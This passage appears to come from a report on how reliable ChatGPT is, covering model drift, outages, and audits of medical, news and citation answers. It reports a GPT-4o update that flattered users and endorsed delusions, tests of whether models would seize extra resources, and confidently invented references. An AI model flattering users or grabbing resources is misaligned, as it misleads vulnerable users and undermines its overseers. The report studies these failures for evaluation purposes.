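Behaviour under the same alias has also changed in conversations with delusional users, which are a more serious matter than spam filters or school mathematics. In *SpiralBench*, a test that Sam Paech released in 2025, one language model plays a trusting person who is drawn to conspiracy theories or shows signs of mania, and talks with a chatbot for 20 turns. A grader then marks harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared Paech's results for gpt-5-chat-latest from mid-August 2025 with new results for the same model name from early October, using 14 opening messages common to both.

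In August the model showed roughly ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour, but in October it showed clearly more helpful behaviour than harmful. GPT-4o was tested in the same two months, and its results stayed about the same. A change in the test, such as a different grader or simulated user, is therefore unlikely to have caused the reversal, because it would probably have changed GPT-4o's results too.

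The sample is small, and the same language model, GPT-5, graded both rounds. Human graders also marked the October conversations and found about 2.6 times as much helpful as harmful behaviour, which supports the direction of the change. The reversal was probably deliberate, because on October 3 OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5's Instant model meant to make it better at recognising users in distress. For those users the change was an improvement. But by November, the August results described a model that OpenAI no longer offered under that name.

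Kirgis and colleagues also tested how much the layers around the model matter by holding the same 14 conversations in the app and through the API. The scores below add up the instances of each behaviour per turn, with each instance weighted from 1 (mild) to 3 (strong).

| | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, app | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful behaviour | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
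| Helpful behaviour | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |

GPT-4o behaved much better in the app than through the API, suggesting outside help about 40 times as often. For GPT-5 the differences are small enough to be chance. OpenAI describes these API names as pointing to the models used in ChatGPT, so the GPT-4o gap probably comes from something in the app, perhaps the system prompt or a router that passes sensitive conversations to another model. OpenAI can change those layers without changing the model, and a tester who checks only the API would miss it.

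### Telling drift from noise

ChatGPT's answers vary from run to run even when nothing has changed, so a drift study needs to measure this normal variation. Chen and colleagues did so for one test, the opinion polls. Between March and June, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed. Running the same version twice changed 2.8% of answers for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so most of the 27% was drift.

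*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026), published in October, turns this check into a general method. Its central step is a null test, in which the tester questions the same unchanged model twice and compares the results as though they came from two versions. The true difference is zero, so any difference the test finds is noise. Kaplan did this for 40 set-ups with questions about whether a model would seize extra resources or access for itself. The method found a difference in 2 of the 40, as expected from a test with a 5% false-alarm rate.

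The method also requires testers to state the smallest drift they could have detected:

smallest detectable drift = 2.8 × standard error

Suppose a tester asks ChatGPT 500 questions in June and 500 different ones in July, and it gets about 90% right each time. The standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 500), or 1.9 points, so the test can reliably detect only a change of about 5.3 points or more. A real change of 5.3 points would show up in 80% of such tests. If the tester reports "no change", ChatGPT could still be giving a third more wrong answers. Asking the same questions both times usually helps, because it removes the luck of getting an easier set. Otherwise, halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions.

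Kaplan tested the method on two small open models and caused the drift himself by training them on partly harmful medical advice. Nobody has yet published a test of the method on OpenAI's updates, where changes are unannounced and researchers cannot access the servers. Even on rented servers, readings of the same unmodified model differed by up to about 3 points between servers.

In one of his tests, a model trained on advice that was 75% harmful looked almost unchanged as long as it reasoned before answering. It gave the unselfish answer 1.2 points less often than a model trained on good advice, a difference within the noise. With reasoning switched off, the gap was 30 points. ChatGPT gives different users different amounts of reasoning, so anyone monitoring it at one setting could miss a regression at another.

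An average score can also hide a regression. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used language models to grade emotional-support conversations from 1 to 10 on nine qualities. From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the overall score fell by only 0.32, but the score for knowing when not to give advice fell by 2.44. If the overall score is a plain average, that one quality accounts for most of the decline. Telling GPT-5 to listen instead of solving the problem raised this score by 3.46, to above GPT-4.1's normal level. As with the happy numbers, the new model could apparently still do what the old one did, but no longer did it without being told to. The graders' agreement with human judgements was weak, so the size of the drop is less certain than its direction.

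### The flattering update

OpenAI has described several ChatGPT regressions in detail, and these accounts show what its tests missed. On April 24 and 25, 2025, when some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made the chatbot flatter users, endorse their doubts and anger, and encourage impulsive decisions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

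OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

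The update's scores on OpenAI's standard test suites were generally good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt "slightly" off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process, and it released the update based on the favorable results. The A/B test was unlikely to reveal the flattery because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the model had also been trained to earn.

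OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, add tests for flattery, and announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this update beforehand because it expected the change to be small.

### A broken switch

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025 with a new router that chose among four variants of the model. Part of the router failed for much of the first day, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT*. Willison (2025) reproduces a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that as a result "GPT-5 seemed way dumber". The models themselves were working as intended, and a developer who called one directly through the API would not have been affected.

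When OpenAI released GPT-5, it also removed its older models from customers' accounts without advance notice. Users objected, many because they liked GPT-4o's manner, and within a day OpenAI said it would bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* (2025) reports that by August 13 users could also override the router by choosing between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking".

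### Goblins

Some drift is too slow and mild to trigger an alarm in any test. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' tendency, starting with GPT-5.1, to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often after that model launched in November 2025. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of the word asked colleagues to include it in a check of verbal tics.

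The main source was "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, which made these mentions nearly 80 times as common in Nerdy responses as in others. OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward for playful language, and the reward favoured answers that mentioned creatures in about three quarters of the datasets OpenAI examined. The habit then spread to responses without the Nerdy personality, probably in part because OpenAI reused some of the model's own outputs as training examples.

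OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and also developed the habit of mentioning goblins. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex against it. The mentions were harmless, but a reward meant for one part of the product had changed behavior in the rest, and the company took months to find out why. The same could happen with a less conspicuous habit, such as rounding figures or leaving out caveats, which a search for a single word would not find.

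### Retired models

OpenAI usually retires older models as it releases new ones. It removed GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and the original GPT-5 from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, although developers could still use them through the API at the time (OpenAI, 2026). Altman had promised in August 2025 to give "plenty of notice" before withdrawing GPT-4o (Willison, 2025). OpenAI announced the date about two weeks ahead.

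A model can also change while it remains available. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a May 28, 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant that kept the model's name but changed its style, with fewer long or bullet-heavy answers. The same update removed canvas, a side panel for editing documents, from the GPT-5.5 models.

Retiring a model is a substantial loss for research because no one can run new tests on it. Narayanan and Kapoor could show what was wrong with the prime-number test only because OpenAI still offered the March snapshot, which let them ask it 500 new questions. Chen and colleagues had also published all their prompts and the models' responses, so others could see the formatting marks. Every drift study should publish its responses, since they remain available after a model is retired, but they cover only the questions researchers asked at the time. For example, no one can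 now use the old alias to test how the August 2025 version of GPT-5 would have treated another kind of vulnerable user.

### Outages and uptime

Sometimes ChatGPT doesn't answer at all. Availability, or uptime, is the share of time that a service works. OpenAI lists incidents on a public status page and has explained some of the larger ones.

On December 11, 2024, ChatGPT and the API were down or badly impaired for about four hours. OpenAI had installed new monitoring software on its server clusters, and on the largest ones the software overloaded the system that lets machines find one another. The problem had not appeared when OpenAI tested the software on a smaller cluster. On June 10, 2025, a routine operating-system update cut many servers off from the network, and at the worst point about a third of ChatGPT requests failed. On November 18, 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that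 handles traffic for a large part of the web, made ChatGPT unreachable for many users, although OpenAI's own systems were working.

OpenAI's uptime commitments depend on the contract. Its terms for individual users, including those who pay, do not guarantee uninterrupted service. Large organisations can negotiate a commitment. OpenAI promised 99.9% uptime for Scale Tier, a plan from 2024 under which developers buy API capacity in advance. That allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, so a four-hour outage uses up more than five months' allowance.

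The percentage also depends on the counting rule. If a third of requests fail for three hours, a rule that counts failed requests gives the equivalent of one hour of complete outage, while a rule that counts only complete outages gives zero. Neither rule would count the broken router of August 2025, because ChatGPT kept answering throughout.

Outages are only a small part of ChatGPT's unreliability. At 99.9% uptime, about one request in 1,000 fails because the service is down. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 with web search, 58 answers in 1,000 contained a major factual error. An outage is also obvious, so it doesn't lead anyone to act on a wrong answer. But it affects every customer at once, and retrying doesn't help. A company that runs its customer support on ChatGPT can keep a second provider in reserve, but that provider's model will have its own faults, which the company needs to test for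 before an outage.

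## Tests on health questions, news and references

Wrong answers from ChatGPT can be harder to notice than outages. It may take an oncologist to see that a fluent answer about cancer treatment is wrong. Doctors, journalists and consumer organisations have therefore put their own questions to ChatGPT and graded the replies. On health alone, the share of bad answers ranges from zero to more than half, depending on who chose the questions and what the graders counted as bad.

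### Fifty questions meant to provoke errors

Nicholas Tiller of Harbor-UCLA Medical Center and colleagues published an audit of five chatbots in *BMJ Open* in April 2026, according to HealthDay (2026). They had questioned the chatbots in February 2025, when ChatGPT's default model was GPT-4o. Each chatbot got ten questions on each of five subjects: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts per subject rated the answers, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. BMJ Group's press release, *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, defines a problematic answer as one that could plausibly lead a layperson to ineffective treatment or harm if followed without professional guidance.

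The experts rated 19.6% of the 250 answers highly problematic and another 30% somewhat problematic. For ChatGPT, 26 of 50 answers (52%) received one of these two grades, according to beSpacific's *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (2026). With only 50 answers, the margin of error is about 14 points either way, so the differences from Grok (58%) and Meta AI (50%) mean little.

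Tiller and colleagues wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, in fields where misinformation is already common, and they acknowledge that this may have inflated the failure rate. Because the questions were designed to find faults, 52% is not an estimate of how often ordinary users get a problematic answer.

The type of question mattered more than the brand of chatbot. Ticong (2026), in *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers*, reports that 40 of 125 answers to open questions (32%) were highly problematic, compared with nine of 125 answers to closed questions (7%). Closed questions usually had a single correct answer. Ticong argues that open questions are closer to what people actually ask. Open questions also usually called for a list, which gives a chatbot several chances to include something harmful.

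ChatGPT added a caveat or suggested seeing a professional in only 28 of its 50 answers, the fewest of the five, and it did not decline any questions. This result is harder to attribute to the questions than the others, because a warning would help in answering, for example, a leading question about an unproven cancer clinic.

### Ordinary questions and human answers

Studies with plainer questions find far fewer bad answers. In *Performance evaluation of large language models in bladder cancer patient education Q&A*, GPT-5.5 answered 20 questions like those patients ask, and the graders found no harmful advice or contradictions of medical guidelines. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because a chatbot that gave harmful advice 14% of the time would still have a 5% chance of giving none in 20 answers.

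Few of these audits compare ChatGPT with people, although a patient's alternative is usually another fallible source. In one that does, *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, graders marked 17.3% of human experts' answers about weight-loss surgery as incorrect, and none of those from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. GPT-3.5 often invented facts in other tests, so its perfect score suggests that the questions were easy or the marking was lenient, but the experts still did worse on the same questions with the same graders.

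When Draelos and colleagues tested chatbots on patients' requests for medical advice, they judged 13% of GPT-4o's answers unsafe, compared with 5% for Anthropic's Claude, according to *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*. This is probably the figure here closest to what a patient would have encountered in early 2025, but ChatGPT no longer offers GPT-4o.

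### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing ChatGPT Health two days after it opened in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports how well it did at triage, which means judging how urgently a patient needs care. The researchers used the web version, which ran on GPT-5 mini, a small reasoning model, according to the paper's supplement.

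The researchers wrote up 30 medical cases twice, once with only symptoms and history and once with measurements such as blood tests. They then made 16 versions of each write-up by changing the patient's race and sex, adding a relative who played down the symptoms, or adding an obstacle such as a lack of insurance. For each of the resulting 960 responses, they asked for one letter: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department now. Three physicians decided which letters were right.

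For half of the write-ups, the physicians accepted only one letter as correct. ChatGPT Health chose it 93% of the time when it was B and 77% when it was C, but only 35% when it was A and 48% when it was D. It told 33 of 64 emergency patients (the 52% reported in headlines) to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The table breaks down those 33 and includes a later test of four textbook emergencies.

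| Emergency | Told to wait, symptoms and history only | Told to wait, with measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis (acid build-up from lack of insulin) | 0 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis, torn aorta | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

The 52% therefore covers only two illnesses and mostly reflects one of them. Counting all six gives 33 failures in 192 responses, or 17%. Neither percentage is the failure rate for emergencies in general, which depends on which emergencies people bring to ChatGPT, and the researchers had no usage data.

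The number 960 also overstates the size of the test. In the published peer reviews, one reviewer pointed out that changing the patient's race or sex hardly affected the answers, so the 16 versions were close to the same question asked 16 times. This repetition helps measure consistency but adds little evidence about other illnesses.

The test of suicide warnings revealed a clearer fault in ChatGPT Health, which can show a banner with a link to a crisis line. For one patient who had thought about an overdose, the banner appeared in all 16 versions of the case without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with normal results. Normal results don't make such a patient safer, so adding them should not have removed the banner.

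Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) goes further, quoting a senior author who calls the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk". The evidence for that is weaker. In scenarios with active suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses when the patient had a method in mind and in 23 of 96 when the patient did not. Of those 23, 16 came from a single write-up. The alerts were plainly erratic, but a different handful of scenarios might have reversed the order.

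Mount Sinai also states that about 40 million people a day were using ChatGPT Health, but Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Health Underestimates Medical Emergencies, Study Finds* (2026) traces that number to an OpenAI report on health questions put to ChatGPT as a whole. ChatGPT Health still had a waiting list.

### A dispute over letters and sentences

OpenAI replied that the study tested immediate decisions, whereas in real use people and the chatbot ask follow-up questions that can change the assessment. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), working in Australia, examined part of this objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. ChatGPT Health was not available in their region, so they used APIs to give the same 60 write-ups to six models, including GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4. They varied the wording of the message and the form of the answer. The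 table gives the share of answers that recommended less urgent care than "emergency department now" on the asthma and ketoacidosis cases.

| Message | Answer as a letter | Answer in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 16.7% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | 20.8% | 50.0% |

Much of the apparent extra danger of free-text answers may come from the scale. With the patient-style wording, every answer rated as not urgent enough was in category C, "24 to 48 hours". Many of these answers told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go straight to the emergency department if a certain sign appeared. The scale has no category for same-day care, so the two language models that graded the answers put this advice in C.

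Format can also have the opposite effect. On a different asthma case, which the Australian team had written with the help of language models, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 25 of 25 free-text answers but chose the letter for emergency care in only 4 of 25. A tester who uses only one format cannot tell which of these effects influenced the result.

Doctors also disagreed about whether the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, had to go to the emergency department at once. The three Mount Sinai physicians, who worked from published guidelines, thought so, but a physician who checked a sample of the answers without seeing the grades did not. A chatbot test can't settle this medical question, and 28 of the 33 failures depend on it.

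Fraile Navarro and colleagues showed that the 52% figure is not a stable measurement, but they did not establish that ChatGPT Health was safe, since they tested other models and none of their formats let the patient answer a question from the chatbot. Three fifths of the free-text answers made going to hospital conditional on something the model did not know, such as a blood sugar reading. The safety of that advice depends on whether the patient takes the reading. OpenAI has since announced Health in ChatGPT, a space for medical records, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*, so the January results may not describe what customers use now.

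### Too cautious about everyday complaints

With a more typical mix of cases, OpenAI's models err in the opposite direction. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) used 45 real cases from an online community where people ask whether to see a doctor. They chose the cases to match natural frequencies, with two emergencies, 30 cases for an ordinary appointment and 13 that needed no doctor. Two physicians decided the correct answers. The researchers ran every case ten times on each of 22 models through an API, in rounds from January 2025 to January 2026.

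The best model, o1-mini, got 74% right. GPT-5.2 with reasoning, the newest model in the test, got 52% right. It made 217 errors in 450 answers, and all but one were too cautious. At least 86 of its 300 answers about cases that needed an ordinary appointment must have recommended emergency care, even if it got every self-care case wrong. A program that always replied "see a doctor, but not in an emergency room" would have scored 67%.

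Most users would rather have an unnecessary appointment than a missed emergency, so accuracy, which counts both errors equally, is a poor summary of these results. GPT-5 missed an emergency in 2 of 20 attempts without reasoning and 3 of 20 with it, while the other models missed none. But the test included only two emergencies, far too few to show that the models catch them.

Asking the same question repeatedly and taking the majority answer did not improve accuracy, because a model that overestimates the urgency of a case tends to do so every time. On average across the models, accuracy fell by 0.2 points. Taking the least urgent of ten answers raised accuracy by 4 points, but that rule would be dangerous for a patient with chest pain.

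The models' stated confidence may not help either. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots underestimated the urgency in 23 emergency trials and reported high confidence in every one. They reported high confidence in 95.6% of all trials, so a user could learn almost nothing from the confidence rating.

### HealthBench

OpenAI's own health test avoids the single letter. The company released HealthBench in May 2025 with 5,000 conversations, and 262 doctors who had practised in 60 countries wrote the marking criteria, 48,562 in all. A criterion carries up to 10 points for something a good answer should contain, or as many as minus 10 for something harmful. GPT-4.1, itself an OpenAI model, decides which criteria a reply meets. The score for one conversation is

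score = (sum of points for all criteria met) / (sum of all positive points available)

Suppose a reply could earn 10 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance, 6 for asking about medication and 4 for plain language, and could lose 8 for recommending a dangerous drug. A reply that tells the patient in plain language to call an ambulance but also recommends the drug scores 10 + 4 − 8 = 6 points out of a possible 20, or 30%.

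GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 16%, GPT-4o 32% and the reasoning model o3 60%. On the 1,000 hardest conversations, o3 scored 32% and GPT-5 with reasoning later scored 46%. This looks like progress. The criteria also give models credit for asking follow-up questions, which the Mount Sinai prompt ruled out.

The scores are shares of points earned, though, not success rates. A reply can miss 40% of the points by leaving out useful details, or earn 80% and still contain a dangerous sentence. In OpenAI's human comparison, doctors who wrote replies without AI help scored about 13%, which doesn't mean that doctors give bad advice 87% of the time. They probably wrote short replies, which meet fewer criteria.

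OpenAI also reported the score for the worst of 16 replies to each conversation, a stricter measure similar to pass^k. By that measure, o3's score was about a third lower. The worst-reply score is a better guide than the average to the risk for a patient who asks only once.

Ramaswamy and colleagues justify testing emergencies by citing HealthBench's group of conversations about emergency referrals. Healthcare Brew (2026) reports OpenAI's position that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment". Girish Nadkarni, the Mount Sinai study's senior author, told the publication that people will realistically use it that way anyway.

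### The chatbot alone and the person with a chatbot

All these tests grade what the chatbot writes, but a patient's safety depends on what the patient then does. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested both in a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. They asked 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to act out medical scenarios from a set of ten written by doctors. Some participants could consult GPT-4o, some Llama 3 and some Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine. Everyone had to name the possible illness and choose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

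When the researchers gave GPT-4o the full scenario, it named a relevant illness 94.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 64.7% of the time. But in each of the three groups that consulted a chatbot, participants named a relevant illness no more than 34.5% of the time and chose the right care no more than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right care about as often and named a relevant illness more often, 47% of the time.

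The transcripts show two places where the knowledge got lost. People often left out important symptoms, and the chatbots named a relevant illness in only about two thirds of the conversations. Participants then often failed to carry it into their answer. If nobody had found the illness without the chatbot's help, the arithmetic would be

P(person right) = P(chatbot names the illness) × P(person reports it, given that the chatbot named it)

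The first factor is two thirds and the product is at most 34.5%, so the second factor can't be much above one half. A model might raise it by asking better questions and ending with one clear recommendation, but knowing more medicine would do little.

The chatbot caused some errors on its own. Two participants used very similar words to describe a sudden, terrible headache, a sign of bleeding around the brain. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

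The trial has weaknesses. The participants were not ill, and someone in real pain may describe it more fully or read the reply more carefully. The researchers used 2024 models through their own interface, and newer models ask more questions. GPT-4o also had an easier task when tested alone, because it received a complete description written by a doctor, which is a reason to distrust tests that rely on such descriptions.

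Repeating the trial with current models would be expensive. Bean and colleagues tried a less expensive method, in which a language model simulated the patients. The simulated patients named a relevant illness about 60% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results poorly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult.

In this study, GPT-4o alone was right more often than not, but people using the models mostly chose wrongly. Reports can easily confuse the two results. Healthcare Brew describes a British study, apparently this one, as finding that language models triaged users incorrectly most of the time. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, discusses both triage studies and says the decisive test will be performance in real-world triage, where he thinks human clinicians are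 still better. Testing ChatGPT this way would require real patients and a record of what happened to them.

### News

The largest expert audit of ChatGPT is *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published in October 2025. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions about the news, in 14 languages. Journalists at each broadcaster graded the answers, about 2,700 in the main comparison, for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising and the separation of opinion from fact. An answer failed if it had a significant problem on any of the five.

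On average, 45% of the four assistants' answers had a serious problem. The rate was 36% for ChatGPT, 37% for Copilot and 30% for Perplexity, while Gemini's rate of 76% raised the average. ChatGPT's most common serious problem was sourcing, which affected 24% of its answers, for example when the cited article did not support a claim.

Some errors were basic. ChatGPT told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that Francis was still pope, weeks after he had died and the cardinals had elected Leo XIV. A model makes this mistake whenever it doesn't search for news that came after its training cutoff, and its answer doesn't indicate that it skipped the search.

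The graders were not neutral, because public broadcasters lose visitors when people read a chatbot's summary instead of their websites, and they have campaigned for rules on how chatbots use their work. Each question also began with an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which gave the chatbots an extra way to fail on sourcing. Nobody graded the broadcasters' own short summaries by the same five criteria, so there is no human error rate to compare with the 36%.

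On the other hand, the questions were ordinary ones that audiences ask, the sample was large, and the same graders assessed all four products. The difference between ChatGPT and Gemini is too big for bias against chatbots to explain. In a smaller round that the BBC ran in December 2024, 51% of the answers it graded had a significant problem. By mid-2025 the BBC's figure had fallen to 37%, but the questions and procedure had changed somewhat, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

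NewsGuard, an American company that sells ratings of news sites, looks for faults instead. In August 2025 it took ten false claims in circulation and asked about each one neutrally, with a leading question, and as someone trying to spread the claim. ChatGPT repeated the falsehood in 12 of 30 replies (40%). Across the ten chatbots in the audit, the average rate of repeating falsehoods had risen from 18% to 35% in a year, while the share of questions they declined had fallen from 31% to zero. Zhou and colleagues found the same shift from refusals to errors in earlier models. ChatGPT's 40% is a rough figure because it rests on only 30 questions. It is also not directly comparable with the broadcasters' 36%, because a third of the questions imitated someone trying to spread a false claim.

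### Invented references

References are easier to grade than medical advice because a grader can check whether the publication exists. Chelli (2024) asked chatbots to find the studies that human researchers had used in 11 systematic reviews, which are surveys of all the research on a question. A reference counted as invented if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong. GPT-3.5 invented 39.6% of its 139 references, and GPT-4 invented 28.6% of its 119. Only 16 of GPT-4's references matched a study in the human reviews, so many of its real references were not the studies it had been asked to find.

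Researchers at Deakin University in Australia published a similar test of GPT-4o in November 2025. They had it write six literature reviews on three psychiatric conditions and checked all 176 references. *Study: ChatGPT Fabricates References More Than Half the Time* (Mallett, 2025) reports that GPT-4o invented 35 references, or 19.9%. Of the 141 real ones, 64 contained an error such as a wrong date or page number, leaving 77 that were real and correct. The headline is wrong because it counts the real references with errors as fabricated, which brings the share to 56%. An invented study is a more serious problem for a student than a wrong page number because it can support a false conclusion.

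The rate depended heavily on the topic. GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression, 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder. An average over these three conditions is therefore a poor predictor of the rate for a fourth. Researchers have written far more about depression, so its best-known papers appear many times in the training data. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that models guess most about facts that appear in their training data only once or never.

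GPT-4o supplied a DOI, the permanent identifier of a publication, for 33 of the 35 invented references. About two thirds of these DOIs led to real papers on unrelated subjects, and the rest led nowhere. A reader who only checks that the link works would accept most of the invented references.

An improvement from 39.6% to 28.6% to 19.9% is plausible, but its size is unknown because the tests used different subjects and tasks. Chelli could also count a real paper with the wrong author and year as invented, while the Deakin team could class it as real but faulty. In the rosacea study, between 18.2% and 50.0% of the references from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.2, did not exist. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, which is unhelpful but does not send readers looking for papers that don't exist.

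### References with web search

Web search should reduce invented references, because ChatGPT can copy a title and address from a page it has retrieved, but that page may be the wrong one. In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave ChatGPT's search feature 200 excerpts from news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and address of each. The researchers chose excerpts whose source appeared in Google's first three results. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the articles, expressed doubt in only 15 replies, and never declined to answer.

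Even a correct link may not support the sentence it is cited for. Kevin Wu and colleagues at Stanford built a program that compares each statement in a medical answer with its cited source, and doctors agreed with the program's assessments 88% of the time. In 2025 they reported that the sources cited by GPT-4o with web search failed to support about 30% of its statements, and that nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. A reader can't confirm such a statement from the cited source, but it may still be true, so these figures are not rates of false answers.

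*Multidimensional Evaluation of Guideline-Based Generative Artificial Intelligence Responses in Traditional Chinese* tested three chatbots on an inner-ear disease. One reply gave a detailed explanation with several references but wrongly said that an American medical guideline recommends pressure therapy. Of the three chatbots, OpenAI's o4-mini-high provided verifiable references most consistently. The study recommends checking separately whether a source exists, whether its details are right, whether it is credible, and whether it supports the claim.

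When ChatGPT uses search, the papers it cites usually exist, so a reader checking a reference has to open the paper and look for the claim. This takes longer than finding out whether a paper exists, which is the first step without search and takes seconds in a library catalogue. A working link also makes people less likely to check.

### A consumer test

In November 2025, the British consumer organisation Which? published scores for six AI tools on 40 questions about money, law, health, travel and consumer rights. Its experts rated the answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, and combined the ratings into one percentage. Perplexity came first with 71%. ChatGPT came fifth with 64%, ahead of only Meta AI.

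Testers asked how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance in an ISA, a British tax-free savings account, when the actual allowance was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error and gave advice that could have led a saver to break the tax rules. ChatGPT also told the testers that most European Union countries require visitors to have travel insurance, which is not true for British tourists on short trips.

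The Which? test reflects customers' needs better than most academic tests, because its questions resemble the ones its readers ask and its experts know the British rules. But its single percentage score combines very different failures. A correct but long-winded answer loses marks, as does a clear answer with the wrong tax limit, but only the wrong limit could cost someone money. The number of answers that could cause a financial loss would be more useful to a buyer. With 40 questions, a few answers could also account for the seven-point gap between ChatGPT and Perplexity.

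Scores for ChatGPT can go out of date quickly because the product changes, whereas a score for a dishwasher remains useful for years. ChatGPT got a new main model, GPT-5.1, in the same month that Which? published its scores.

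## From a test score to a claim of reliability

Someone who reads that ChatGPT scored 95% on a test will often conclude that they can rely on it. The score alone doesn't support that. The conclusion also needs these premises:

1. The questions were new to the model.
2. The testers used the product that customers use.
3. The grader could tell right answers from wrong ones.
4. The sample was large enough.
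5. The model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use.
6. The questions match the user's operational profile, and the result still holds after the latest update.

None of these holds perfectly for ChatGPT, but some of the gaps do far more damage than others.

### Questions from the training data

If we know how many test answers a model has memorised, we can easily calculate how much contamination raises its score. Suppose a model answers 70% of new questions correctly and has memorised the answers to a fifth of a published test suite. It will score 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 70% = 76% on the suite, but will still answer only 70% of a customer's new questions correctly.

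Outsiders don't know how many test answers a closed model has memorised. OpenAI can search its training data for test questions, but everyone else has to rely on the model's output. They can ask it to produce examples from a named dataset, or give it the start of a test question and measure how closely its continuation matches the original. A close match is strong evidence of contamination, but Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) point out in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* that the lack of a match proves little. Some providers block output that overlaps heavily with the training data, and a model can benefit from training on a question without being able to recite it.

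Writing new questions of the same kind works better because it measures the benefit directly. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote more than a thousand new problems in the style of the GSM8K math test. Some smaller models did much worse on the new problems, but GPT-4 did about as well as on the original ones.

OpenAI used a similar check on GPT-6 Astra, which had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, so it built a second version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that the software's maintainers didn't know about. It can't have memorised those two, so at least part of its skill is real.

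### Test questions that researchers gave away

Researchers can cause contamination themselves when they test ChatGPT. OpenAI may train later models on what people type into ChatGPT unless they opt out, though since March 2023 its policy has excluded text sent through the API. Balloccu and colleagues reviewed 212 papers that had tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 by early October 2023. In 90 of them, the researchers had used the web version, and together they had sent OpenAI about 4.7 million items from 263 datasets. They had sent more than half of those datasets almost in full. Balloccu and colleagues found no sign that any of these researchers had opted out. Some had also included the correct answers, either as worked examples or for ChatGPT to use in grading.

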